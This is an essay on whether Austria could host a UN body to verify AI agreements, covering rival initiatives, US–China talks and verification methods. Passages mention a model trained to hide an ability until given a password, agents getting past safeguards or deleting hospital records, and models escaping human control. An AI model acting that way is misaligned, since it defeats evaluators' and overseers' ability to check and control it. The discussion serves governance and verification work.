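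A centre like this would be closer to a scientific panel than to an inspectorate. It would be much easier to set up, because governments could join without accepting any duties and companies would have less reason to lobby against it. But it would also do much less, because experts can examine a model only if its owner lets them, and Pröll's centre would have no rule to invoke if the owner refused. The IAEA had a similar weakness until the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

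It isn't clear whether Stocker has accepted the narrower plan or whether the two men were speaking to different audiences. The agenda leaves the centre's tasks, funding and institutional basis to be worked out with the foreign ministry and international partners, according to APA-OTS. The Austrian public can comment on the whole agenda online, and the government wants to turn it into a coordinated national strategy in the first half of 2027.

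### The missing authority

The Austrian Greens, who are in opposition, replied on the day of the announcement that the government should first do its work at home. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, required each member state to set up two authorities by 2 August 2025. One supervises AI products on the market, and the other approves the organisations that certify them. Austria had missed the deadline by more than a year.

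Süleyman Zorba, the Greens' digital policy spokesman, said in APA-OTS's *Zorba/Grüne zu Stocker* (2026) that, as a result, nobody in Austria was stopping prohibited uses of AI or checking high-risk systems. People did not know where to complain, and companies had no reliable office to ask for advice. He added that the government was introducing AI in its own administration, including an assistant called GovGPT, without an independent body to check whether it followed the rules. Zorba wanted parliament to create the authority by the end of the year and give it enough staff and money. He also complained that large data centres were going up around the country without a national plan for their sites or electricity.

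Zorba called Vienna a good place for international cooperation on AI and did not oppose the centre, but he complained about the order of priorities.

This argument about hosting is weaker than it sounds. Austria hosts the IAEA without a nuclear power industry, so an AI centre would hardly depend on Austria's own AI authority. A host needs to keep the promises in its headquarters agreement, and Austria's record on that is much longer than its record on the AI Act.

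But the comparison with nuclear power is limited, because Austrians decided not to use nuclear energy, whereas their government failed to carry out a law that it had helped to adopt. If Austrian diplomats ask other countries to accept outside scrutiny of AI, somebody will ask who scrutinises it in Austria. The government could remove this embarrassment fairly easily by passing the law that Zorba wants.

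### Can an EU member pass as neutral?

A more serious difficulty is that the EU has already chosen its approach to AI. The AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell in the European market, and the European Commission enforces its rules on the most capable general-purpose models. The Commission's president also signed the September call. An American company might therefore suspect that a centre in Vienna would spread European rules in the UN's name, especially if the chancellor says the centre should write the rules.

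Pröll's promise of no additional regulation seems to answer this suspicion, though he did not present it that way. The centre's legal form would also help, since UN members from every region would control it and Austria would have no more say over its findings than it has over nuclear inspections.

The test-ban treaty is also a good precedent. Austria had been in the EU for more than a year when diplomats finished the treaty in 1996 and named Vienna as the seat of its organization. The United States, Russia and China all signed it, so they evidently did not think that EU membership disqualified a host. However, the EU did not regulate nuclear testing, whereas it does regulate AI, and the companies concerned are mostly American and Chinese.

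The Kipppunkt agenda gives China a separate reason for doubt. In the same speech where Pröll offered a centre to build trust between states, he promoted an Austrian and German initiative to bring TikTok's European business into European hands. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, is Chinese. The agenda's options range from restrictions on the platform to a European takeover. Pröll also proposed a European Community for Computing Power, modelled on the coal and steel community of the 1950s, in which states would link part of their computing capacity and invest together. He wants Europe to be able to decide what infrastructure it runs on.

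These policies are defensible, and neutrality law does not forbid any of them. But they show that Austria belongs to one of the competing technology blocs and wants to strengthen it. Austria can be militarily neutral and still take sides over AI, and Beijing and Washington are likely to judge it by its AI policies.

Austria's two selling points also conflict. Kugler, from the chancellor's party, promotes the country's neutrality, while Stocker promotes its position as the only UN seat in the EU. The EU location appeals to European governments because it would keep an important institution close to Brussels, but it gives governments outside Europe a reason to consider Geneva, Nairobi or Singapore. Pröll was probably wise to mention neither point when he described Vienna on 19 November as a place of diplomacy, science and cooperation.

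Vienna could still be an acceptable host. China and Russia both belong to the chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague, even though the Netherlands is in the EU and NATO. Austria is not neutral about AI, so perhaps it should not claim to be, and should argue instead that it is a reliable and experienced host.

### Singapore's incident-reporting pilot

At the October meeting, Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, argued for starting small before building new structures. He proposed a voluntary pilot scheme in which interested countries would share reports of serious AI incidents. His model was aviation, where investigators study accidents and near misses so that other airlines and manufacturers can avoid them.

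The scheme would fill a gap in what governments know about the safety of frontier models. Most of their information comes from the companies that develop the models, but the ministries, hospitals and businesses that use them every day sometimes see failures that the developer has not reported. For example, if an AI agent in a hospital starts to delete patient records and a nurse stops it before it does any harm, the hospital may have no legal duty to tell anyone. A hospital in another country could then have the same problem a week later.

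Wong set out the steps in order:

- The participants agree on categories of incident and on the details that each report should contain.
- They look for secure ways to collect the reports and exchange them across borders.
- They run the scheme, find out what works and identify the practical difficulties.
- Only then do they consider a wider framework.

Countries could choose whether to join the exchange, which would respect legitimate security and commercial secrets, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). Wong also wanted small groups of countries from different regions to lead particular tasks and build on existing efforts rather than duplicate them.

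On 12 October, at an event held by the Singaporean bank DBS, Wong called for an independent global watchdog that could audit AI systems and gradually tighten its requirements (Zaidi, 2026, *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies*). His proposal goes further than the centre Pröll described in November. Wong and the Austrians disagree mainly about what should come first.

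The history of the test-ban organization, one of Austria's own models, gives Wong some support. Scientists spent two decades trying out its monitoring system before there was a treaty or a headquarters in Vienna. The obvious objections are that AI is developing too quickly for a twenty-year trial and that a pilot can become an excuse for never going further.

The aviation comparison also supports Wong's argument a bit less than it needs to. Airlines and regulators learn from voluntary reports, but within a system of binding rules. The country where an aircraft crashes has to investigate, and the standards are set by the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency with its headquarters in Montreal, in a NATO country. A voluntary AI scheme would get most of its reports from users with nothing to hide, and none about models that companies keep for their own use, because those models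 have no outside users to report on them.

Security would be the hard part of the design. A detailed account of how an AI agent got past a safeguard helps attackers as much as defenders, but if participants remove the details, others learn less from the reports. Participants would also have to decide who keeps the database. Even a small pilot would need a host that they trust with their secrets, though this could be a government office or a national safety institute rather than a new organisation.

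The pilot and the centre could fit together, since exchanging incident reports is the kind of confidence-building measure Austria wants the centre to support. If the pilot succeeded, Vienna could offer to house it permanently. But governments might see no need to pay for a headquarters if the pilot had worked well without one.

In a joint statement, Finland and Norway announced talks among experts from interested countries on how to make AI safer and more secure. They set no timetable, adopted neither plan at the meeting, and did not say that the pilot would go ahead.

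### Paris and Bridgetown

Some of the same governments took a different approach on 9 November, when the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed a declaration in Paris with ten companies and four civil society groups. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the signatories. The companies were Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The civil society groups included LawZero, the research group of the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. All the countries except Bahrain belong to NATO. The list, which remained open, did not include Austria, Switzerland, Singapore, Google or any Chinese company.

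The signatories agreed on a "structured framework for cooperation" rather than an organisation with a headquarters. They promised to develop a common way of evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools. The framework is to focus on dangerous misuse, such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and on models that escape human control. The signatories pointed to an existing international network of evaluation bodies for the technical work. National authorities remain responsible for enforcement, with help from independent evaluators.

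They also agreed to publish their evaluation findings in a standard format, leaving out anything sensitive, and to create a public repository. It could hold test methods, risk assessments and stress test results. Such a repository is mostly a website, so it doesn't need to be run by a neutral country.

The Paris signatories' work is a bigger problem for Austria's proposal than anything the Greens said. Two of the three tasks Austria proposed in October were evaluating models and developing standards, and the signatories have started on both without a new institution. They also include companies that own frontier models, which have not signed up to Austria's proposal. But China and most other countries have not signed in Paris. The best remaining case for a UN centre is probably that it could give those countries a say in evaluations that Western governments and companies would otherwise run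 by themselves.

Countries in the Global South made a related demand on 23 November at the Special Summit on AI Safety, which Barbados and the UN held in Bridgetown. Participants wanted stronger institutions for dealing with AI risks, particularly in poorer countries, and shared regional pools of AI chips. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged member states to develop a multilateral framework within a year and establish independent oversight. He also asked for independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, similar to what Austria and Singapore had each proposed in October.

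Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said that the summit had heeded the Finnish–Norwegian call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*. Austria can take some encouragement from Guterres's words too, because a framework with independent oversight would need an office somewhere. But the one-year deadline is very short, given that the IAEA took almost four years to get from Eisenhower's speech to its first General Conference, with both superpowers in favour. Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, 2026), so his successor will have to hold governments to the deadline.

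## What the United States and China have done so far

A UN centre in Vienna could not do much about frontier AI without the United States and China. The UN's scientific panel on AI estimates that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The United States and the Soviet Union both already wanted the IAEA in 1956, but as of 2026 China has founded its own AI organisation in Shanghai and the United States opposes global rules on AI. The United States has, however, started talking to China directly.

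### The organisation in Shanghai

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a Shanghai conference in July 2025, where he also presented a 13-point plan for governing AI (Carnegie, 2026). For a year, no country formally announced that it would join. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). Eight more, including Iran and Vietnam, signed at the end of the month (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By 9 November, the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members (Yicai, 2026).

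WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law in Greece, goes through the agreement article by article. The organisation is meant to match members that need AI technology with members that can supply it, help countries train people, and coordinate national strategies, rules and technical standards. It is also meant to encourage open-source AI and support the UN's work on governance. Its stated purposes include addressing the risks of AI collectively, but its functions don't include inspections or checking whether members keep their promises.

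After Li's speech, an article on the international-law site Völkerrechtsblog cited the IAEA as a precedent and proposed that WAICO monitor compliance with safety standards. The governments that signed in July instead chose something closer to a development agency. WAICO's decision-making Council may set up subsidiary bodies, so it could add a technical evaluation unit later. That unit would still need a member's consent to examine that member's models, as the IAEA needs a state's consent to apply safeguards.

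The emphasis on training suits the members. Before the UN's July dialogue on AI in Geneva, the organisers asked governments, companies and others what mattered most. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put building their own capacity first, and that most of the other groups chose safety. A government with few computers and no frontier models has more to gain from courses and equipment than from inspections of AI laboratories in California.

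The Council decides by consensus if it can. If not, two-thirds of the members present and voting can carry a decision, provided that two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members:

members needed for a meeting = 2/3 × 38, rounded up = 26

votes needed if those 26 all vote = 2/3 × 26, rounded up = 18

Fewer than half the members could therefore make a decision. Magliveras mentions no veto for China, but China will have plenty of influence without one because it proposed the organisation, hosts it and supplies much of the technology.

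The WAICO agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature approved it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and the foreign ministry said that China was the first to ratify. Two more countries can therefore bring WAICO into existence, whereas the test-ban treaty has waited 30 years for all 44 states on its required list to ratify. Magliveras worries that so low a threshold could leave a handful of members running an organisation meant for dozens. A member can leave with a year's notice.

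WAICO may also accept money from companies and individuals if the Council approves and the gift doesn't distort its work. That is tolerable for a body that arranges training and business partnerships, but an inspectorate could hardly take money from the developers whose models it examined.

### Who stayed out, and why

The United States and every EU country, including Austria, stayed out of WAICO. Britain, Japan, India, Switzerland and Singapore apparently did too, since none of them is on the list of the first 37 members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), published by SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese technical standards. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes all 29 original signatories as countries of the Global South, though Russia, Belarus and Serbia do not fit that description well. Most members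 are in Asia, Africa and Latin America, and a Chinese official told Chatham House privately that Beijing wants many more from those regions.

A commentary on the Hungarian university site Ludovika attributes Washington's absence to its opposition to regulating AI, and the EU's to its own AI law, which would be hard to reconcile with WAICO's approach. Putting the headquarters in Geneva instead of Shanghai would have removed neither objection, so location was probably not the main reason for the absences. Western governments so far have no reason to send WAICO confidential test results on their companies' models. Location would matter more if WAICO collected such secrets, because those governments would not want them kept in China.

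Several countries evidently see no need to choose a side. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed both the WAICO agreement and the Finnish–Norwegian call for control of frontier AI, and Kazakhstan also belongs to an American-led group on AI supply chains. This is mildly encouraging for Vienna, because countries that have joined WAICO could also join a UN centre.

China's position is less clear. It presents WAICO as supporting the UN, and Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that President Xi Jinping had launched in 2023. China also belongs to the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate, so it accepts inspectorates based in other countries. But it has just set up an AI organisation at home, so it has less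 reason to campaign for a headquarters in Austria than the Soviet Union had in 1956.

### American opposition to international control

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. President Trump also opposed global rules that he said could hold the technology back, speaking at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

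The United States attended the UN dialogue in July, though only at working level. It sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who talked about adopting AI, economic growth and liberty. Washington has stayed away from some other UN bodies, but it gave no sign at this one of wanting the dialogue to lead to an institution.

American domestic policy is a more serious obstacle to an inspectorate than any speech. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to give the federal government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing or approval. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have separately agreed to let a government centre evaluate their models before release. The American government therefore depends on the companies'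 cooperation, and it can't promise foreign inspectors a right of access that it doesn't have itself. Congress would probably have to change the law before the United States could join an inspectorate with real powers.

The Trump administration supports some international arrangements. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a group that aims to secure the supply of chips, rare earths and other things the AI industry needs. By June 2026 the group's non-binding declaration had 24 signatories, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU. Thirty-four countries joined the United States in a separate statement that favoured growth. The State Department coordinates Pax Silica from Washington. Like China, the United States has not looked for a neutral seat for the body it leads.

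### From Geneva to Shenzhen

US and Chinese officials first met to discuss the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account of their meeting.

Trump and Xi discussed guardrails for AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). They got further in Washington in September, when the White House announced a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*). It also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

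The dialogue's odd name comes from the same summit. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, which most AI in use today is not. The label does no harm in a conversation between presidents, but if it appeared in a treaty, its drafters would have to decide which systems the term covered.

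The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. The United States had tightened its controls on advanced chips just before the meeting.

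The most specific result became public a day later, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work. Involvement could mean that an officer approves a list of targets chosen by a machine, or that the officer studies each target for an hour. Until the two governments spell out which they mean, they could hold quite different views of what they have promised, and an inspector would have nothing to check.

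This is a softening of American policy, since the administration now accepts that it has AI issues to settle with China and is more willing to talk about them. But Trump repeated his opposition to global AI rules on the day he met Xi, and there is no sign yet that he would accept an international body.

### Could direct talks replace a host?

For most of the Cold War, Washington and Moscow checked each other's weapons without an international organisation. September's incident channel resembles the hotline they set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Under the 1987 treaty that banned their medium-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases. Americans were also stationed outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviets outside a plant in Utah. The two governments exchanged treaty notifications through centres in their capitals.

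Neutral states mostly provided venues for negotiations. The talks that led to the first limits on nuclear missiles alternated between Helsinki and Vienna from 1969 to 1972, but neither city gained a permanent inspectorate as a result. If the United States and China follow this pattern, Geneva and Vienna can expect to host delegations and perhaps a signing ceremony, but not a permanent inspectorate. The two countries together hold nine-tenths of the largest supercomputers' capacity, so they could also do a lot without other countries' help.

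However, the arms treaties relied heavily on satellites, which can count missile silos but can't show what an AI model has learned to do. Each side would need much closer access to the other's most valuable technology. The US government might find Chinese officials inside an American AI company harder to accept than Soviet officers outside a factory gate, and the Chinese government would feel the same about Americans inside a Chinese company. Both might more readily admit inspectors from other countries who work for an organisation bound to confidentiality. A bilateral deal also could not control some of the most capable models. Anyone can download Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, and run it in a third country.

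The IAEA's history is more encouraging for a would-be host. After Eisenhower's speech, American and Soviet diplomats exchanged notes about his plan for months. Moscow at first refused to discuss an agency without a promise not to use nuclear weapons, but by 1956 it was helping to write the Statute. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is the source of most of the inspectors' work, also developed from identical drafts that the superpowers submitted in Geneva in August 1967.

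But the superpowers dealt with each other's missiles directly and used the IAEA mainly to check that other countries were not building bombs. The treaty didn't oblige either of them to accept safeguards. An AI inspectorate could start in the same way if the United States and China both wanted to keep dangerous models from smaller states and private groups. It would be politically easier to create than a body that inspected the two of them, but it would cover only about a tenth of the computing power in the UN panel's estimate. The other members would also resent it at least as much as India resented the nuclear rules.

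The dialogue's next steps should show whether the two governments need a host state. If they write down definitions, exchange data over their own channel and let each other's experts visit, they will have little use for one. Handling a serious incident well between themselves would also suggest that they don't need one. A host would have better prospects if they disputed the facts of an incident and both wanted an outsider to examine the evidence, or if they proposed a common text to the UN. The clearest sign that they wanted a host would be a joint request to its government, such as the one Austria received from the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain in 1959.

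The evidence currently favours direct talks, but only slightly, because they have produced so little. The next UN dialogue, in New York in May 2027, will be a modest test of American intentions. The dialogue's current mandate provides for no further session, so the United States will have to decide whether to support an extension, oppose one, or again send an adviser to talk about growth.

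## What an AI inspectorate would need from its host

Like the IAEA, an AI inspectorate could do much of its work abroad, needing little from its host beyond premises, visas and immunities. But researchers who have studied how to verify compliance with an AI agreement also want a secure data centre where inspectors could examine a company's model without anyone being able to steal it. The IAEA never needed such a facility, and hosting one would be much more demanding. It would also run on chips that neither Austria nor Switzerland makes.

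### Data centres, training runs and evaluations

Suppose governments agree that developers may release a frontier model only after testing how much it would help someone make weapons of mass destruction. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, uses a rule like this to work out what inspectors would have to establish. Inspectors would check that the developer ran sound tests, and ran them on the model it then released. They would need an account of what else the developer's data centres had been doing, in case it had trained another model there. They would also have to look for undeclared data centres.

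Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so inspectors would probably never visit a hospital or a university. They also warn that a developer can follow a technical rule and still build something dangerous. Inspectors might confirm that a training run stayed below an agreed number of operations without learning whether that limit was low enough.

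Nobody could verify international AI rules today. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from an Oxford research group, Harack, Trager and colleagues think that a few years of serious work would make verification possible for data centres. They are much less hopeful about AI in weapons, because armies don't want rivals to examine their equipment.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

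Many scholars doubt that an AI inspectorate would have anything as tangible to measure as the uranium that IAEA inspectors can weigh. Hatz collects their objections in her review.

The same chips can train a model that reads X-rays and one that breaks into a power grid. Nuclear technology has a similar double use, which is why safeguards exist. This weakens the objection that AI is a general-purpose technology, whereas nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military equipment. One of the works Hatz reviews concludes from the 1987 missile treaty that verification is easier if the parties make permitted and forbidden systems easy to tell apart.

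Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that a data centre could connect its chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The outside links could carry text answers to users but would be too slow for the group to take part in training a large model. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code.

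A government can pass a law that compels AI companies to admit inspectors, so the obstacle is political. This makes another point from critics, that private companies build AI while governments ran the early nuclear programmes, less important than it seems. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Companies own many of those plants.

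Copying is much harder to deal with, because stealing a model's weights would leave no gap in an inspector's accounts. Chips are also harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive. The usual reply is Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), which Hatz cites to balance the sceptics. Baker thinks AI verification could be about as manageable as nuclear verification if inspectors concentrate on the chips, which are physical objects that only a few factories can make.

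That reply covers the training of large models, but not copies of existing models or research ideas. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight high-end chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers at the frontier would still need equipment that inspectors might notice. But if better methods keep reducing the computing power that dangerous models require, chip inspections will gradually miss more of them.

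Hatz also records political doubts, including that AI changes faster than international institutions do and that governments don't agree about its dangers as they did about those of the atomic bomb after Hiroshima. One of the works she reviews argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were equally vulnerable and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. On this view, the United States and China would first need a similar understanding about AI, which no host city can provide.

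Several scholars in the review would combine functions from different existing institutions because the IAEA is an imperfect model for AI. A small state might therefore do better to bid for one function, such as testing equipment, than for a complete "IAEA for AI".

### Counting the chips

In Baker's hypothetical treaty, each state would declare its advanced chips to an international organisation, giving the location and identifier of each one. It would also declare its chipmaking machines. Data-centre-grade chips would be allowed only in factories, data centres, storage sites and disposal sites, or briefly in transit between them.

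Inspectors would then visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure no chips are removed. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start immediately if governments let them in. The pair would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because so few companies make the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as usable now, but notes that it requires many staff and can't provide continuous monitoring.

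Chips could also report roughly where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means that the chip must be nearby:

greatest possible distance = signal speed × delay ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km a second, so a chip that answers a server in Vienna within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 km away. The chip proves its identity with a secret digital key, but someone who extracts the key can move the chip to another continent and have a different machine near Vienna answer for it.

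The American government may use these methods before any international body does. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using them to enforce export controls, which would also show how well they might work in a later AI agreement.

Satellites and records of electricity use can reveal a large hidden data centre. On-site inspections give much better reassurance, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), but they require the state's consent. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a member can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, but according to Scher, no member has ever done so.

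Scher lists whistleblowers first among ways to find secret projects. He suggests rewarding them as the American securities regulator does. That agency gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. He also proposes guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

Only a state can grant asylum, so the inspectorate might need its host to promise asylum to engineers from secret AI projects, a promise the IAEA does not have from Austria. Keeping it would be awkward, because an Austrian government would probably be happy to shelter an engineer from a Chinese project but might hesitate over one from an American project. If it treated the two differently, it would lose much of its credibility as a neutral host.

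### Checking a training run without seeing it

A count of the chips doesn't show what they have been computing. Developers won't hand their training data and model weights to foreign inspectors, so Harack and colleagues propose a way to check them in secret. It relies on cryptographic commitments, which work like fingerprints of digital files. A fingerprint doesn't reveal what is in a file, but any change to the file would produce a different one. The procedure goes roughly like this:

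1. While the developer trains a model, hardware in its data centre takes fingerprints of the data, the code and the weights.
2. The developer gives the fingerprints to the inspectors and keeps the files.
3. Later, it brings the files to a data centre that both sides have inspected. Computers there take the fingerprints again. If they match, the files are genuine.
4. The computers then run checks on the files. Both sides have approved the code, and neither can see the other's secrets.
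5. Only the result leaves the building.

Some AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, already have security features that could produce the fingerprints. New features would take years to reach enough chips, and nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues therefore see more promise in separate devices attached to the network, which could use older and simpler chips that both sides can inspect. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines such a device, which would sit on the connection between a data centre and the outside world and record the traffic for later checks. Such devices provide no information about data centres that lack them, a limitation that *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges for a related design.

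Genuine files don't prove that the developer described its training run honestly. Inspectors can test the description by repeating part of the run. They start from a saved version of the half-trained model, feed it the same data and see whether they get the next saved version. Repeating everything would cost as much as the original run, so they would choose pieces at random:

chance of catching a false record = 1 − (1 − share of false pieces)^(number of pieces checked)

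Suppose inspectors divide a run into 10,000 pieces and repeat 100 of them, or 1 percent. If the developer has falsified 5 percent of the pieces, the inspectors have a 99 percent chance of repeating at least one falsified piece. If it has falsified only 0.1 percent, their chance falls to about 10 percent. Both figures assume that repeating a falsified piece always exposes it. Baker and colleagues list data and code designed to fool such checks among the unsolved research problems.

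The remaining task is to make sure that the data centre had no time for a secret run. Scher and Thiergart describe a form of bookkeeping that resembles the IAEA's:

unexplained chip-hours = (number of chips × hours) − chip-hours of confirmed work

A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm 95 percent of its work, 3.6 million chip-hours are left unconfirmed. At a typical speed, that is enough for about 5 × 10^24 operations, or half a percent of a very large training run of 10^27. That amount looks safe for one site in one month, but a government could combine the unconfirmed hours of many sites over a year, so inspectors would have to add them up for the whole country.

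Inspectors could evaluate models in the same secure data centre. The fingerprints would show that they were testing the model the developer had released, but not that the tests were good. A developer might also train a model to hide an ability until someone enters a password. Scher and Thiergart think the science of evaluation is too young to answer many important questions about a model, even if the security works perfectly.

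Automated checks will sometimes give an unclear answer, and human experts may then have to look at the files. Harack and colleagues point out that operators can wipe a computer's memory but not a person's. They suggest that the experts might report only a yes or no, perhaps with a flag that both sides could see from outside the building. Afterwards the experts might have to stay away from AI companies for some years. In the most extreme version they would live in isolation, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most cases. A host's labour laws would probably not allow it either, unless the headquarters agreement let the institution override them.

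### Where the trusted data centre should stand

Most of the technical literature barely covers location. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, explicitly excludes legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. Harack and colleagues do consider location, and conclude that a neutral state might be "one of the best overall options".

They argue that the developer's government fears that someone will steal its model. The inspecting government fears that someone will tamper with the results or steal its secret tests, which would let a developer prepare for them. Each would feel safer with the data centre on its own territory and would object to putting it on the other's, so a third country is the obvious compromise.

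This is a better argument for neutrality than any that applied to the IAEA. The agency's files are confidential, but neither superpower had to send its most valuable technology to Vienna. However, Harack and colleagues mean a state that is not strongly aligned with either side, which is looser than permanent legal neutrality. Singapore might qualify, but Austria might have to work harder to persuade Beijing and Washington because it belongs to the EU and has its own AI ambitions.

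The host could still seize the building, keep out staff or equipment, or listen for signals coming from inside. To guard against this, both governments would watch the site, and nothing would go in or out unless both agreed. Each might also reserve the right to wipe or physically destroy every device that holds data, without asking the other. Austria's agreement with the IAEA contains nothing like that. The host would have to let a foreign government destroy expensive machinery on its territory with almost no warning, and its fire brigade would need to know the method of destruction.

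Harack and colleagues don't think the data centre would give its host much diplomatic power, and they suggest several sites in different countries so that no host could win concessions by threatening to close one. The argument for several sites is the stronger point, because if an agreement required a check before each release, a host with the only data centre could hold up every frontier model in the world. Austria and Switzerland should perhaps consider offering a site each instead of competing for a single one.

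Harack and colleagues write that construction of such a building could start soon, but that some of the security problems have no publicly known robust solution. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Disconnecting the site from the internet would keep out many attackers, but would also make it harder for the two governments to monitor the site from home.

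A host could begin more modestly with a workshop for testing equipment. Both sides would have to examine the network devices, cameras and sensors before anyone installed them, because neither would trust the other to do it alone. Harack and colleagues propose a shared facility where engineers from both sides could test the hardware together. It would need good laboratories and tight security, but not thousands of AI chips or anyone's model weights. The IAEA's laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, are a similar facility.

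### How many chips it would take

The size of the trusted data centre depends mainly on how much of each training run inspectors want to repeat, and how quickly:

chips = operations ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × seconds)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it reaches in practice. Take a run of 10^27 operations, of which inspectors repeat 1 percent, or 10^25, within 30 days. If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and reaches 40 percent of that:

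10^25 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000) ≈ 9,600 chips

At 1.4 kW each, including cooling and other equipment, the chips would draw about 13 MW. That is less than a tenth of CERN's average demand, and either Austria or Switzerland could supply it. The chips would cost more than the power. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, they would cost about $290 million, almost twice what donors gave for the uranium bank in Kazakhstan.

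These inputs are illustrative, since developers rarely publish the size of their runs. The chip speed is roughly that of the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. The other rows in this table assume a newer chip that is 2.5 times as fast and uses 2 kW:

| Work to repeat in 30 days | Chip speed (operations a second) | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of a 10^27 run | 10^15 | 9,600 | 13 MW |
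| 1% of a 10^27 run | 2.5 × 10^15 | 3,900 | 8 MW |
| 0.1% of a 10^27 run | 2.5 × 10^15 | 390 | 0.8 MW |
| 1% of a 10^28 run | 2.5 × 10^15 | 39,000 | 77 MW |

Inspectors who checked only a tenth of a percent of a training run could therefore work with a few hundred chips, which would fit in an ordinary commercial data centre. If training runs became ten times larger and the share stayed at 1 percent, the host would need an industrial-scale site. The governments could avoid this by letting the share fall as the runs grow. The chance of catching a false record depends mostly on how many pieces inspectors check, so they could divide a larger run into more pieces and still check 100.

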